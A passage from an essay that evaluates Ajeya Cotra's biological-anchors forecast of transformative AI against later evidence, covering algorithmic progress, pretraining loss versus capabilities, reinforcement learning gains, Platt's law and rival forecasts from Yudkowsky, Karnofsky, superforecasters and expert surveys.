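The uncertainty about algorithms spans four orders of magnitude, as wide as Carlsmith's main range for the brain. A single multiplier may not even be the right way to represent algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that transformers' advantage over the previous kind of language model grew with the compute both received, so the gain depends on the scale at which one measures it. In February 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page called algorithmic progress "the least understood driver of AI progress".

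By the middle column's figures, the Claude models of 2026 have passed the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy. That counts slightly against the low end of Cotra's range, which she gave little weight anyway. If growth continues at 10.7 times a year and transformative AI arrives in 2030, it will have taken about 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is between her estimates for short and medium horizons. That would be only weak support for the brain-sized network, because at that rate an arrival in any year from 2026 to about 2038 would fall between the lifetime and evolution medians.

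Alexander also uses METR's tests to argue that the short-horizon anchor must be wrong, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures how long a task a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to tell whether a change helped. Models trained mostly to predict the next word now complete work that takes people hours, which is a reason to expect that training can use shorter horizons than Cotra feared.

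### Predictable progress, unpredictable abilities

Results from OpenAI's training runs offer a more direct test of Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knows how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, the company's models developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

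OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. This counts in his favour, because forecasters could extrapolate compute, and even the loss, but couldn't predict what a model with a given loss could do. The biological anchors were meant to supply that missing step.

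Yudkowsky's own guess about the technology has done less well. In 2021 he suspected that scaling up GPT-3 would stop helping at roughly the level of GPT-4. The loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then fell a good deal further.

In the meantime, progress came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, well below o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when these reasoning models appeared.

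Yudkowsky had expected a new method to overtake the old one before 2050. Alexander doesn't think this change was big enough to count as a new method, and he is probably right. Reinforcement learning was decades old in 2020, and Cotra's horizon was meant to estimate how much compute it would need. Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late, but so far he has been wrong about why. He reasoned that either the existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones, and the first seems to have happened.

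### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also distrusted Cotra's date because it fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt. According to the rule, people always forecast that AI is thirty years away, as Cotra did in 2020.

The forecaster Matthew Barnett plotted past predictions against the law and thought it held up well enough for a joke. Karnofsky looked at the same chart and disagreed. He thought a trend line through the points would not be close to Platt's, and would have predicted a date more than thirty years ahead for Cotra. The forecasts in this dispute are few, but they show how the distances have changed. (Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did not work from the brain.)

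| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2038 | 50 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2040 | 42 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Crox | 2025 | 2030 | 5 |
| Cotra | 2026 | Early 2030s | About 6 |

Before 2022 the distances average 36 years and range from 24 to 50, so the law is roughly right about the usual range but too precise. Since then it has failed. Cotra's date moved ten years earlier within two years, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months.

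Even if forecasts had fit the law perfectly, that would not have shown that any particular one was wrong. If AI arrives in 2030, someone who always said "thirty years" was right in 2000, twelve years early in 1988 and twenty years late in 2020. The law is mainly useful as a warning that forecasters may adjust their inputs until the answer sounds respectable. One reader of Alexander's review suspected Cotra of this. Alexander replied that she had only one good study of algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little room to adjust that input. The reader answered that her 2022 revision shortened the forecast by changing about five other things, so she had room to adjust those. Neither can prove whether she adjusted her inputs to get a respectable answer, and an honest forecaster might do so without noticing.

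### Compared with what?

Christiano and Karnofsky both ask people to compare brain-based forecasts with the alternatives available at the time. Karnofsky thinks the usual alternative was a feeling that AI was far off and not worth discussing. Compared with that, Moravec's date of 2038 looks excellent and Cotra's 2050 looks good.

Other forecasters did worse than Cotra on questions that already have answers. In 2022, a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024 and $100 million by 2030. OpenAI probably spent about $50 million on GPT-4 that same year. Cotra had projected $1 billion by 2025, which was somewhat high for a single run (GPT-4.5 probably cost about $400 million) but far closer. She deserves credit for this projection, though she based it on budgets and hardware rather than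 on the anchors.

Expert surveys sometimes did better on the date itself. In a 2014 survey, the median AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040, ten years earlier than the median in Cotra's 2020 forecast. A larger survey in 2016 gave 2061, so a forecast based on surveys could have been earlier or later than Cotra's, depending on the survey.

Yudkowsky offered no alternative distribution, so his record is hard to score, though in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, he guessed that AI would take surprisingly long from there. His claim that Cotra's date was too late has held up better so far.

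Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra used overlapping estimates of the brain and the same long fall in the price of computing to forecast the same event. When it comes, it will provide only one result, so averaging their errors would wrongly treat them as three trials of one method. If AI transforms the economy before 2030, somebody who gave that a 40% chance in 2020 would beat Cotra's 8% by a ratio of five to one. That would be some evidence against her approach, but a reader who began with ten-to-one confidence in it would still favour it by two to one.
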